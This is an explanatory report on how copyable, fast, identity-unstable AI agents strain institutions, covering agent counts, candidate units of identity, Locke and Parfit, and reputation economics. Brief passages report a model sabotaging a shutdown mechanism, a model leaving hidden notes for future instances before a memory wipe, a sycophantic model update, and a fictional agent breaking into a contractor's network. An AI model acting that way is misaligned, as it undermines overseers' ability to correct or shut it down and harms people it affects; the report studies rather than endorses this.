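# AI agents that can copy themselves, act at high speed and lack a stable identity: what this does to institutions

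## What institutions assume about their participants

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that works out the steps toward a goal and carries them out through tools, accounts or payments. A person might ask one to book a trip, repair a program or run an online shop. Agents therefore take part in institutions designed for people. Courts, markets, elections, rating systems and computer networks depend on participants who can be counted, stay the same over time, can be held accountable for what they do and act at a pace others can follow. AI agents can lack all of these traits. Their operators can copy them in moments, they can act far faster than a person, and they have no body to give them a stable identity.

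### What an AI agent consists of

Definitions of "AI agent" differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, combines elements of several without settling the dispute. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) name two differences between agents and other software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world, for example with an airline's booking site. It can also adapt to a task that its user has only partly specified, while an ordinary program needs exact instructions.

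Every AI agent runs on a model, a trained system that its developer stores as a file of numbers called weights. Running the model creates an instance, a process with its own instructions and working memory. Chan and colleagues compare instances to operating system processes, since one program can run as several processes that each hold different data. Several instances can share one machine, which can handle their requests in a single batch.

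Instructions are text that sets the agent's job and limits. Some come from the company that offers the product, often hidden from the user, and some come from the user. Memory holds the conversation so far and any notes the agent keeps in files. Tools are outside services the agent can call, such as a browser or a payment system. Credentials, such as passwords or access keys, let whoever holds them act under a given name or permission, so an agent that shares its access key with a copy lets the copy act under the same name or permission.

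The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or runs it in a business, and the user gives it tasks. A single company can fill all three roles. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, usually the user or the user's employer. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). The developer of such a model has no list of the instances that other people run.

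A copy is a new instance that shares another's model and, in some cases, its memory or credentials. A fork occurs when two agents continue from one agent's state, for example when an operator saves an agent's state halfway through a job and resumes it twice. The two agents may then diverge. A lineage is an agent together with all agents descended from it by copying or forking. These definitions leave open how many agents there are after a fork.

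### Rules and the means of applying them

An institution is a set of rules and the means of applying them. Social institutions such as courts, elections and firms apply their rules through people, such as judges, clerks, voters and managers. Computational institutions apply theirs through software: a marketplace's rating system averages buyers' scores, access control checks whether a credential permits a request, and a consensus protocol lets many computers agree on one shared record even when some of them fail or cheat. Software will usually apply a rule even to a case that the rule's writers did not foresee, whereas a judge can at least notice that the case was unforeseen.

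Most real arrangements mix the two kinds. Hadfield and Koh describe markets as relying on property, contract and agency law, and also on private bodies that record past behaviour or run clubs that can expel offenders. Markets relied heavily on such bodies during Europe's commercial revolution, before modern regulators existed.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an act and bear consequences if the explanation fails. Enforcement makes a rule hold in practice by blocking the forbidden act or penalising it afterwards. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check. The three can occur separately. A password check enforces a rule without holding anybody to account, because it rejects a wrong password without identifying who typed it. A public inquiry may establish who was responsible but have no power to punish them.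 Long-standing business partners may trust each other without thinking of contracts or courts.

Trust between strangers usually depends on knowing who the other party is and being able to hold them accountable. Chan and colleagues expect people to deal more readily with an AI agent that has a verified link to a legal entity, because anyone harmed could then seek redress. They compare this with ride-hailing, where identity checks on drivers reassure passengers. The law does not recognise AI agents as legal entities, so accountability requires linking each agent to somebody the law does recognise.

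### Five assumptions

Many institutions allot something to each participant, such as one vote per citizen, one discount per customer, or one vote per computer in some consensus protocols. These rules work only if each participant is distinct. Copying removes that guarantee, because the operator of one agent can present it as a thousand participants. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to gain influence. Chan and colleagues give an online voting system as an example of a target.

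Even a single firm can find it hard to count its agents. When Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365, its service for managing agents, on general sale in May, it included a way for customers to discover which agents were already running on their own Windows machines. Microsoft also describes a registry that covers "shadow agents", which nobody has registered. Microsoft calls the problem "agent sprawl" and has a reason to stress it, because it sells the remedy. But *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (Paoli, 2026) reports that the company admitted in August that its own operating model for the service was still unfinished.

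Credit records, professional licences and contracts for future delivery all depend on the party involved continuing to exist and remaining the same party. An AI agent may not remain the same, because its operator can swap its model, rewrite its instructions, wipe its memory or restart it under a new name. Operators make some of these changes for ordinary engineering reasons. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an industry event in November, records a practice that the developer Clement Pang described, in which a long-running agent "retires" before the system has to compress its overfull memory. A fresh agent starts, and the two exchange knowledge before the old one shuts down. A customer or supplier negotiating with the agent might never learn that it had been replaced.

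Damages, fines, deposits and prison deter people because people have money, liberty and prospects to lose. An agent normally owns nothing, and deleting one instance leaves the weights and every other instance intact. Deterrence also requires that what a participant wants stay stable long enough for a threat to influence it. The evidence was mixed when Hadfield and Koh surveyed it in late 2025. They cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models behaved much like the textbook economic agent, with consistent preferences, and work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenged the stability of those preferences. They concluded that too little was known even about the models of the time, and that findings on one generation might not carry over to the next.

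Juries, second opinions and audits are valuable because people judge separately, so when one person makes a mistake, there is a fair chance that another will not share it. Prices can also depend on independent judgement. Suppose AI agents shop for people and sometimes misread what they want. Hadfield and Koh state that prices would still reflect what people want if each buyer had little effect on the price and the agents' mistakes were independent of one another and averaged out to zero. Copies of one model can easily violate the independence condition, because the same bias may recur in every purchase they make. Hadfield and Koh raise the same worry about firms that all use copies of one agent, whose errors would then add up across the economy instead of cancelling out. This argument describes a mechanism, and measurements are needed to establish how strongly the errors of real models are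 correlated.

Institutions also assume that participants act slowly enough to be supervised. Courts, inspectors and managers need hours, months or years to notice a problem and respond. AI agents act much faster. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, or over 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. People still supervise the agents, but they see only what software has selected for them. The pace of human decisions was also a limit at Microsoft. Garima Tiwari, a product manager for Agent 365, told Paoli that the hardest part of managing agents had been the "weekly rhythm" in which security, identity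 and business teams look at the same facts and decide together.

Some institutional delays will not shrink however fast agents become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even a self-improving AI could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. Such fixed intervals can protect people from haste, but they also leave agents more time to act between decisions.

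| Assumption | Institutions that rest on it | Agent property that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can count the participants | Elections, per-customer limits, consensus protocols | Copying: one operator can present many instances |
| Participants persist over time | Credit records, seller ratings, licences, long contracts | Unstable identity: operators can replace, fork, rename or reset an agent |
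| Participants can lose something they value | Damages, fines, deposits, imprisonment | Unstable identity and copying: the agent owns nothing, and other copies outlast it |
| Participants judge separately | Juries, audits, second opinions, market prices | Copying: instances of one model may share their mistakes |
| Participants act at a pace others can follow | Court orders, inspections, human approval, market supervision | Speed: agents act faster than people can review |

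Ely and Szentes modelled an extreme case of copying, which Hadfield and Koh summarise in an earlier version of their chapter. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one. If buyers could tell mutants from ordinary machines, prices would steer resources away from them. When buyers cannot tell them apart perfectly, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, machines end up producing only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. No economy today resembles this model, but it shows that the price system has always needed participants whose relevant traits others can recognise.

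### Legal identity had to be invented

Hadfield and Koh show that the human traits behind these assumptions, which software lacks, are only partly natural. In their account, legal identity emerged with trade and cities, once people began dealing with strangers. As early as the fourth century BCE, the state of Qin, which later unified China, imposed surnames on its population so that officials could tax people, conscript them and make them work. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. A man qualified as a citizen if he was the legitimate son of two Athenian parents and had registered in the same village unit as his father.

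Modern states register births and deaths and issue identity numbers, and people need these to use the courts, public benefits and many private services. Companies must also register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Registration makes both sides more willing to sign a contract, because each can take the other to court. Private institutions rely on the same records. A credit rating agency could not operate without a consistent way to identify whose debts it was rating.

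These examples give hope to designers, because states have created identities before, even for companies, which have no bodies. But surnames and birth registers relied on each person having one body, which lasts a lifetime and cannot be duplicated. The company register is a closer precedent for AI agents. It relies on substitutes for a body: named officers, an address, and assets that a court can seize.

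Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents still lack comparable infrastructure. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. An authorised body could keep the identity private and release it for legal action. Such a link is a thin identity. A thick identity would define the boundaries of an AI actor with lasting goals of its own, so that sanctions could target the actor itself.

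### Older strains on the same assumptions

Corporations, anonymous accounts and trading programs strained these assumptions well before AI agents did. One owner can set up many companies, close one and carry on with the next, and a company may be judgment-proof, holding too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Online, a service can often trace an act only as far as a pseudonym. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, roughly $1 trillion in market value vanished within about 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh say automated trading probably made the crash worse.

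Institutions have adapted to new kinds of participants before, which gives some reason to think they will adapt to AI agents too. Company registers and trading halts, for example, have worked tolerably well. But these fixes relied on people staying closely involved. A shell company still needs somebody to sign for it, and it moves no faster than its staff. An anonymous account can drop its name overnight, but for a long time a person had to write its posts. Trading programs were fast and easy to duplicate, but they did one narrow job through accounts at brokers that the exchange knew. An AI agent can combine copying, speed and a disposable name across open-ended tasks.

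The cost of adding a participant has also changed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the high cost of training a model over millions of instances because software is easy to copy. Raising and educating a person takes decades and yields one participant. Running the copies still costs money. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says its agent application uses about 92 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, or about 60 million per active user, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. The supply of chips and electricity therefore limits how many agents can run, whereas births, hiring and paperwork used to limit the number of participants.

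### How many agents are running

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. That description is already out of date, but operators publish few counts, and the figures they do publish measure different things.

Anthropic's figure comes closest to a count of agents running at once. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026, all doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform. This excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers. Microsoft's figure is 50 million, which Duprey (2026) attributes to the company's chief executive in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*. Such a total may include agents that people set up but seldom use, so it is a poor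 guide to how many are active at a given moment. DeepSeek counts users of its agent application, who numbered 1.54 million on 4 November 2026, up from about 271,000 at the end of September. Each user might have had several agents at work or none.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at the institute Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the hardware produced over the next two years could support. Based on projected shipments of the specialised memory that AI chips require, they put the number at tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this, and Li and Bye ask whether there will be enough work for so many agents. Even ten million agents, the bottom of the lower range, would be more than 300 times the number that Anthropic had running on its platform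 in August.

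## What counts as one agent

Any count of running agents depends on what counts as one agent. If an assistant splits a job among seventeen copies of itself, its operator could report one agent or eighteen. The question rarely comes up with people because a person's body, memory, character and legal name stay together for life, whereas operators can separate these in software.

In his essay *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so each tree is in one sense an individual, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest single organism on Earth. Kulveit thinks whether to count Pando as one organism or 47,000 depends on why somebody is asking.

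### Copying, forking, merging and replacing

The most limited way to copy an agent is to start a second instance from the same weights. The new instance has the same skills and trained habits but no record of what the existing one has done. Copying with memory adds the earlier conversation or notes, so the new instance also has a record of the job, whom it is for and how far it has got. If the notes contain an access key, the copy has that too. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that whoever makes a copy must choose whether to include the weights alone, the weights and standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far.

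A copy with memory may just help the agent it came from. It becomes a fork when both instances continue as the earlier agent. Their files can be identical when they split, so nothing in the files identifies one as the original.

Merging joins separate records into one. OpenLife, an experiment with long-running agents, combined each agent's sessions on different messaging channels into a single continuous record. If two branches have acted separately, somebody must also decide how to handle conflicting notes, and the merged agent may have to deal with promises that each branch made without the other's knowledge.

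Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state removes whatever it learned after the save, but doesn't undo actions such as sending emails or spending money. Replacing the model under an unchanged name, by contrast, keeps the agent's records but changes its skills and habits.

| Operation | Weights and skills | Memory and current goal | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a second instance | Shared | Absent unless the operator supplies them | Only those the operator supplies |
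| Copying with memory | Shared | Duplicated up to the moment of copying | Duplicated if the notes or settings contain them |
| Forking | Shared | Duplicated, then free to diverge | Often available to both branches |
| Merging | Already shared if both use one model | Pooled, perhaps with conflicts | One set or both, as the operator decides |
| Restoring an earlier state | Usually unchanged | Cut back to the saved point | Old ones return, though some may have expired |
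| Replacing the model | Changed | Kept | Kept |

None of these operations duplicates money or legal standing. Two forks with the same payment key draw on one bank balance. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of technical standards and regulation, traces an agent's authority back to a person or organisation with legal standing. Copying a credential therefore lets more processes use the same grant of authority but doesn't create a new one. Such sharing is common. In a survey the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

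### Copies are cheap, but running them is not

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about eleven minutes. Most new instances don't need this transfer. If a server already has the weights loaded, starting another instance takes little more than opening a new conversation.

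The instance starts to cost money when it does some work. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses, or 800 billion operations if it uses all 400 billion. Handling many instances in one batch saves money because the chips can read the weights once for all of them. But the chips must still do the arithmetic for each instance, and each conversation takes up additional memory. A thousand copies working at full pace therefore need close to a thousand times the arithmetic of one.

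In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) made agents bear this cost. They ran six agents with lasting memory for about twelve weeks, charged their computing to a budget and treated an empty budget as death. An early setting woke an agent every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, but dozens of them overnight used up most of the day's budget, and the agent did little except wake and go back to sleep. The researchers began with a fixed balance of $600, but no agent earned enough to keep going on it, so they switched to an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first income any of the agents had earned by itself.

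An operator can create a thousand names for almost no money but has to pay for each worker it runs. This makes an institution that allots something to each name much easier to flood than one that requires each participant to do expensive work.

### Six candidates for the unit

AI safety researchers often treat the weights as the agent, for instance when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. Weights are fairly easy to identify and stay the same until someone retrains them. But under this definition, an AI tutor in Lagos and a trading agent in London count as one agent if both use the same model.

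An instance, meaning a single running process, is a much narrower unit. Engineers already identify running processes, and Otsuka and colleagues describe short-lived certificates that distinguish thousands of simultaneous processes with the same configuration. Such a certificate proves which process is connecting, but not what it will do next. The process can also change during what a user experiences as one conversation, since different machines may produce successive replies.

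The persona is the character an agent presents: its name, manner and apparent values. *The Pando Problem* distinguishes it from the weights. The same weights can support a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky one that Kulveit names Fraud. He also expects that developers could recreate a character fairly faithfully on a different model, given enough examples to train it on. He offers no experiment to support this, and a recreated character that sounded the same might still act differently when money is at stake.

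The philosopher David Chalmers would count agents by chains of memory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a mind in the full sense. The thread continues when its text passes from one machine to the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that he compares this to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents between clicks even though it exists on no single computer. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) thinks it is reasonable to look for a physical location but that the search reaches a dead end. Most institutions can accept that, since a court, for example, rarely needs to know which chip produced a sentence.

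A deployment is a service that an operator runs for some purpose, using a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials. It is roughly what a customer means by "the airline's booking agent". The operator can change every part of it, so what counts as the same deployment depends partly on the operator's own records. Counting a lineage as one agent avoids some of that dependence, provided somebody has recorded which agents descend from which.

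### Three test cases

Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service built on another company's model. Cheap agents built on Qwen, an open-weight model, test the router and nearby access points. The connection improves. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. An AI agent had entered default passwords, and the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The records show that an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude authorised one route. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

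In the second case, an ordinary one, a dental practice has used the same purchasing assistant for two years. One night the provider replaces the model, but the assistant keeps its name, notes, email account and unpaid orders. In the third case, a hotel's agent signs a contract for 500 chairs. The hotel then forks the agent so that one branch can arrange delivery while the other shops for carpets.

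| Unit | Assistant and seventeen copies | Model replaced overnight | Fork after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent, along with every other customer's instances | A different agent | One agent |
| Instance | Eighteen agents | A different agent | Two agents, of which at most one is the process that signed |
| Persona | One agent, if the copies keep the character | The same agent, if the character survives | One agent |
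| Chain of memory | Up to eighteen branches | The same agent | Two branches that both have the record of signing |
| Deployment | One agent | The same agent, if the operator's records treat it so | One or two, depending on how the hotel registers them |
| Lineage | One family | Unclear, because a swap is neither a copy nor a fork | One family |

In the network story, a sanction on the weights would hit customers who had nothing to do with the break-in. An instance is a precise target, but the process that authorised the route may have ended minutes later. The persona is poor evidence because the records contain only a name that an agent gave itself, which any program can write. The deployment leads to the householder's account if the mysterious agent was part of it, but Arbel and colleagues leave open whether that agent worked for MeshBoost, an outside network-mapping service. Lineage covers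 the assistant and its seventeen copies but not the Qwen agents, which did part of the work and descend from another model.

A supplier with an unpaid invoice has every reason to treat the dental practice's assistant as the same customer, but a supplier that has learned how the assistant bargains may need to learn it again. ChatGPT users faced a similar change in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o under the same name. Arbel and colleagues cite the company's admission that the new version tried to please users, including by validating their doubts and reinforcing negative emotions.

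The chair contract is harder because the two branches have equally good claims to be the agent that signed it. The hotel owes the seller for one order of chairs, however many branches remember placing it. Which branch may cancel the order or must deal with a complaint depends on how duties are divided after the split, not on how many branches there are.

### Locke, Parfit and the agent that splits

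John Locke connected identity with responsibility in a chapter he added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in 1694. He distinguished a man, meaning a living human body, from a person, a thinking being that can regard itself as the same at different times. In his account, someone is the same person who did a past act if their consciousness extends back to it. Locke called "person" a forensic term because it is used to assign actions and the praise or blame for them. He thought that punishing someone for an act they were never conscious of would be like punishing one twin for what the other did because the two looked alike.

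If stored memory can stand in for consciousness, Locke's test makes both branches answerable for the chair contract. A new instance of the same model would not be answerable, because it has no memory of the contract. But an operator could exploit the test by restoring an agent to a point before it committed a fraud. The restored agent would have no record of the fraud, so under the test it would not be responsible.

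Locke considered whether a drunkard who remembers nothing the next morning should be punished for what he did. He thought courts may punish him because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence. With software, courts might be able to tell, since system records can show when an operator erased an agent's memory. They would then need another reason to hold somebody to account, and the operator's decision to erase the memory is an obvious one.

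In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each of his brothers' bodies. Both people who wake up believe they are Parfit, have his character and seem to remember his life. They cannot both be Parfit, because they would then be the same person, and they are two people. Nor is there any reason to pick one over the other. Yet it would be strange to say he has died, since he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked.

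Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R consists of overlapping links of memory, intention and character, which he thought could have any cause. Unlike identity, R can hold between one earlier person and two later ones. On this view, everyone may already know all the facts, and no further investigation would reveal which branch of the hotel's agent is "really" the signer, so the parties or the law have to choose a rule.

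Arbel and colleagues choose a test that depends on goals, because they want legal penalties to influence what agents do. They too use twins as an example, here called Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever she or Betty behaves badly, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. Now suppose that each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes or hand over her own assets before a court can seize them. The law must then treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

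Counting agents by their goals has a clear purpose, but it requires facts about those goals that are hard to obtain. Agents from different companies may pursue one goal together, and copies of one model may work for rivals. Arbel and colleagues add that two instances can behave alike for different reasons. A goal may also refer to the agent itself. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does it, and an agent might similarly want to complete a task itself rather than leave it to a copy.

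Arbel and colleagues find a hint of self-concern in experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when asked to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies. The results are consistent with that inference, but the warning about the only copy also makes the scenario more dramatic, and changes in wording can affect a model's choices for reasons unrelated to self-interest.

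### How stable models' behaviour is

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows that a model's choices can depend on trivial details of how the options are presented. The researchers asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options over ten time horizons, then swapped the order of the options. Several families of models were very inconsistent at horizons of one to five years, with some giving the same answer in fewer than half of the pairs. Choosing at random would give the same answer about half the time, so a lower score means that position was driving the choice. The researchers also changed the option labels from a and b to x and y, and put the choice into eight different settings. The share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points across settings in some models and barely moved in others.

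An earlier experiment, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), found that the values two models expressed were only weakly stable across 14 conversational contexts. On a scale where 1 is perfect stability, Mistral-7B averaged 0.215 and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 0.334, although both had been among the steadiest models in the researchers' previous tests. Stability was lower when the opening message was longer. Both models are small and old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best systems, but the test is still useful for anyone who plans to rely on an agent through a long negotiation.

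These experiments are evidence against using the weights alone as the unit for predicting behaviour. Instructions can matter a great deal, as they seem to have in OpenLife. Its software originally included instructions that each agent was a personal assistant with no independent goals and must not seek to preserve itself. In late April the researchers removed this text and described the agents as artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, but Masumori and colleagues made several other changes during the run and say they cannot isolate the effect of this one.

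Their agents also grew more distinct from one another. Sami and another agent, uro, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two others ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the remaining two each ran on a model no other agent used. The researchers converted each agent's writing into numerical representations of its content, then measured how cleanly the six agents' writing separated into clusters. For text the agents produced on their own initiative, separation was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In conversation, it stayed near zero.

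The measurement does not establish that memory caused the divergence, because it pooled all six agents and does not show how far those on the same model grew apart. Masumori and colleagues also caution that the measurement reflects the agents' concerns and activities and does not establish a stable personality. Researchers could test the effect of memory more cleanly by forking one agent many times, giving the branches different histories and comparing them with branches whose memories they had wiped.

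### Whether stored memory is enough

Instability alone does not disqualify agents from being lasting participants in institutions. People also give different answers when a question is reworded, and they forget most of what they do. A corporation can replace every employee and still owe its debts. If institutions can work with people and corporations despite this, an agent with good records might have enough continuity too.

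The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that records can make a series of replies the work of one agent. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his example of a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. One doctor offers to pass a full transcript to the next and says this will make the successor the same doctor, which nobody would accept. Birch thinks chatbots are in the same position, because separate computing events in different data centres produce the successive replies and only the text connects them.

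The essay replies that the comparison leaves out the different brains, moods and experiences that doctors bring to the same notes, whereas a model's state depends on its weights and the conversation. To match the chatbot, the second doctor would need the first one's exact brain state and entire sensory history. Parfit's relation R might well hold between two such doctors. The essay also denies that randomness in a model's replies breaks the connection. A person who lets a lottery choose between a walk and a pizza remains the same person whichever it picks.

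This reply works best for a conversation that stays on one model. It works much less well for the dental practice, where the new model has the old one's notes but not its weights, so Birch's comparison to a replacement doctor is fair. Stored memory can carry over the facts of an unpaid order, but it cannot ensure that the new model will treat those facts as the old one did. People also tend to change gradually and in ways their colleagues can see, whereas a provider can replace a model between two emails.

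The agents in OpenLife developed their own way to check continuity. They sign one another's memory files using a hash, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. The signatures show that established agents recognised a particular record at a particular time. Under a companion protocol, an encrypted copy of an agent can move to a new host only after the group agrees that the old host has died. If this works, it prevents a rescue from accidentally leaving two copies running, although a dishonest operator could still run a second copy where the group cannot see it.

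Memory may also survive where the operator does not expect it. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. An institution that treats a reset as the start of a new agent would have to check that no memory survived the reset.

### Different units for different institutions

Otsuka and colleagues warn that confusing the layers of an AI system leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. The layers they distinguish have very different lifetimes. A model lasts until it is retrained, a configured agent lasts for a session or task, and a running process often ends sooner. A grant of authority lasts as long as its terms allow. A single register that gave each agent one number could not track all of these.

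An institution should choose the unit that suits its task. A regulator fixing a dangerous flaw from training needs to find every deployment of the affected weights. A security team stopping an attack in progress needs to identify the instance and its credentials. The chair seller needs to identify the hotel, which is the legal party, and perhaps needs a record of which deployments may act for it. A reputation is useful only if whatever produced the past conduct is still in place, so a rating for the dental practice's assistant should at least show that its model has changed. A limit on votes or free trials should usually apply to the person or organisation behind the agents, because an operator can multiply instances, personas, memory threads and deployments at will.

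Penalties meant to influence agents themselves are the hardest to assign, because they require a group with shared goals and something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose creating such groups through A-corps, legal entities that humans own and AIs run. They expect AIs to sort themselves into groups with common goals to protect the entity's assets.

Responding to one incident can require identifying several of these units. In the home-network story, the contractor would want to block the intruding process immediately. Anthropic would want to know whether the same weights had done this elsewhere, and the FBI would still need the name of a person or company.

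## Reputation when names are cheap

A reputation is a record of past conduct that others use to predict what someone will do next. It is also a sanction, since people who learn of a seller's misconduct may take their business elsewhere. A record can help with prediction even when no sanction is possible, as when reviews help buyers avoid a bad model of office printer. It deters cheating only if it stays attached to someone who wants future business.

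An operator can escape a bad reputation by whitewashing, which means dropping the name attached to it and returning under a new one. People could always do this by moving to another town, but they had to leave their home and customers behind. The operator of an AI agent can keep the same model, notes and tools and change the name in seconds.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick studied the economics of whitewashing before AI agents, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when eBay and online support groups were the new places for strangers to meet. They mention a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in one support group. After members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and she was last heard of in another group, where she said she was dying of AIDS.

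In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, while the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. Each period, a fixed share of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and receive full cooperation. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single act of cheating. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one mistake would end all cooperation.

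A sturdier arrangement imposes dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes cheat them. Players who cheat and then change their names face the dues again, so they gain nothing by it. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to remove the temptation to cheat and change names. Average earnings fall from 1 to about 0.95 per period, a loss of roughly half a unit per player over an average stay of ten periods.

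Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers pay dues, if the population is large and mistakes keep occurring at some low rate. An established name must be worth enough more than a new one to stop its owner from cheating and starting over. Nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, so honest newcomers face the same disadvantage. The least value is lost when the dues go to established players, whereas making newcomers start with tiny trades prevents larger ones that would have benefited both sides.

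Dues of this kind were already common. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship to a known buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, a trader without a record had to send their card first and trust the other to send theirs.

### A worked example

The loss in Friedman and Resnick's model is small partly because cheating gains a player only one extra unit. A simpler calculation shows what happens when the gain is larger. Suppose an honest agent earns a profit of h per period. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of profit a period from now, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the business will end. If the agent stays honest forever, its business is worth V = h/(1 − d).

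The agent could instead cheat a customer for a one-off gain of g. It would then pay c for a new name and earn nothing for n periods, until customers trusted that name. Honesty pays if

d(1 − d^n)V + dc ≥ g − h

The right-hand side is the extra money that cheating brings in today. The left-hand side is the later cost of cheating, which is the profits missed during the wait plus the price of the new name. Let h be 1 and d be 0.95, so V is 20, and suppose new names are free.

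| Periods before customers trust a new name | Largest gain from cheating that the wait deters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 13.2 |
| They never trust it | 20 |

If a new name can trade without a wait, the threat of a bad record doesn't deter any theft that pays better than an honest sale. Longer waits deter larger thefts, but honest newcomers have to wait too. A wait of five periods costs a newcomer about 4.5 units, or 23% of the value of the business, and a wait of twenty periods costs 64%.

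### How spare names undo the wait

The formula assumes that the operator registers a new name only after cheating. An operator who plans ahead can register spares and let them age. Suppose customers trust any name that is at least five periods old, and the operator already has six such names. Each period, it cheats under one of them and registers a replacement. When it has used all six, the first replacement is old enough to use. The operator can cheat in every period without waiting, so n is effectively zero and the waiting period again deters no gain above 1.

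A platform could ask for a history of satisfied customers rather than just an old account. Copies of an agent can fake this history by buying from one another and leaving good reviews. A human fraudster would find it tedious to keep up a dozen invented customers, but an agent's operator can leave that to software.

Charging for names works better against spares, because every spare costs as much as the first name. In the example, a fee of about 4.5 with no wait is as strong a deterrent as a five-period wait. But participants differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones, and there a fee large enough to restrain the wealthy keeps the poor out. They also mention a bond that players forfeit if they misbehave, but this needs an authority that everyone trusts to judge misbehaviour.

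Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and then certifies the name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. They compare it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so the signature comes through on the letter inside. Players can then distrust every other kind of name. In the model this restores full cooperation without dues, and nobody learns which person uses which name. It would also prevent anyone from stockpiling spare names. But the intermediary has to check people's true identities to recognise those it has already served. An AI agent has no such identity apart from its operator's, so the certified name would have to belong to the operator.

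### When a good name is worth burning

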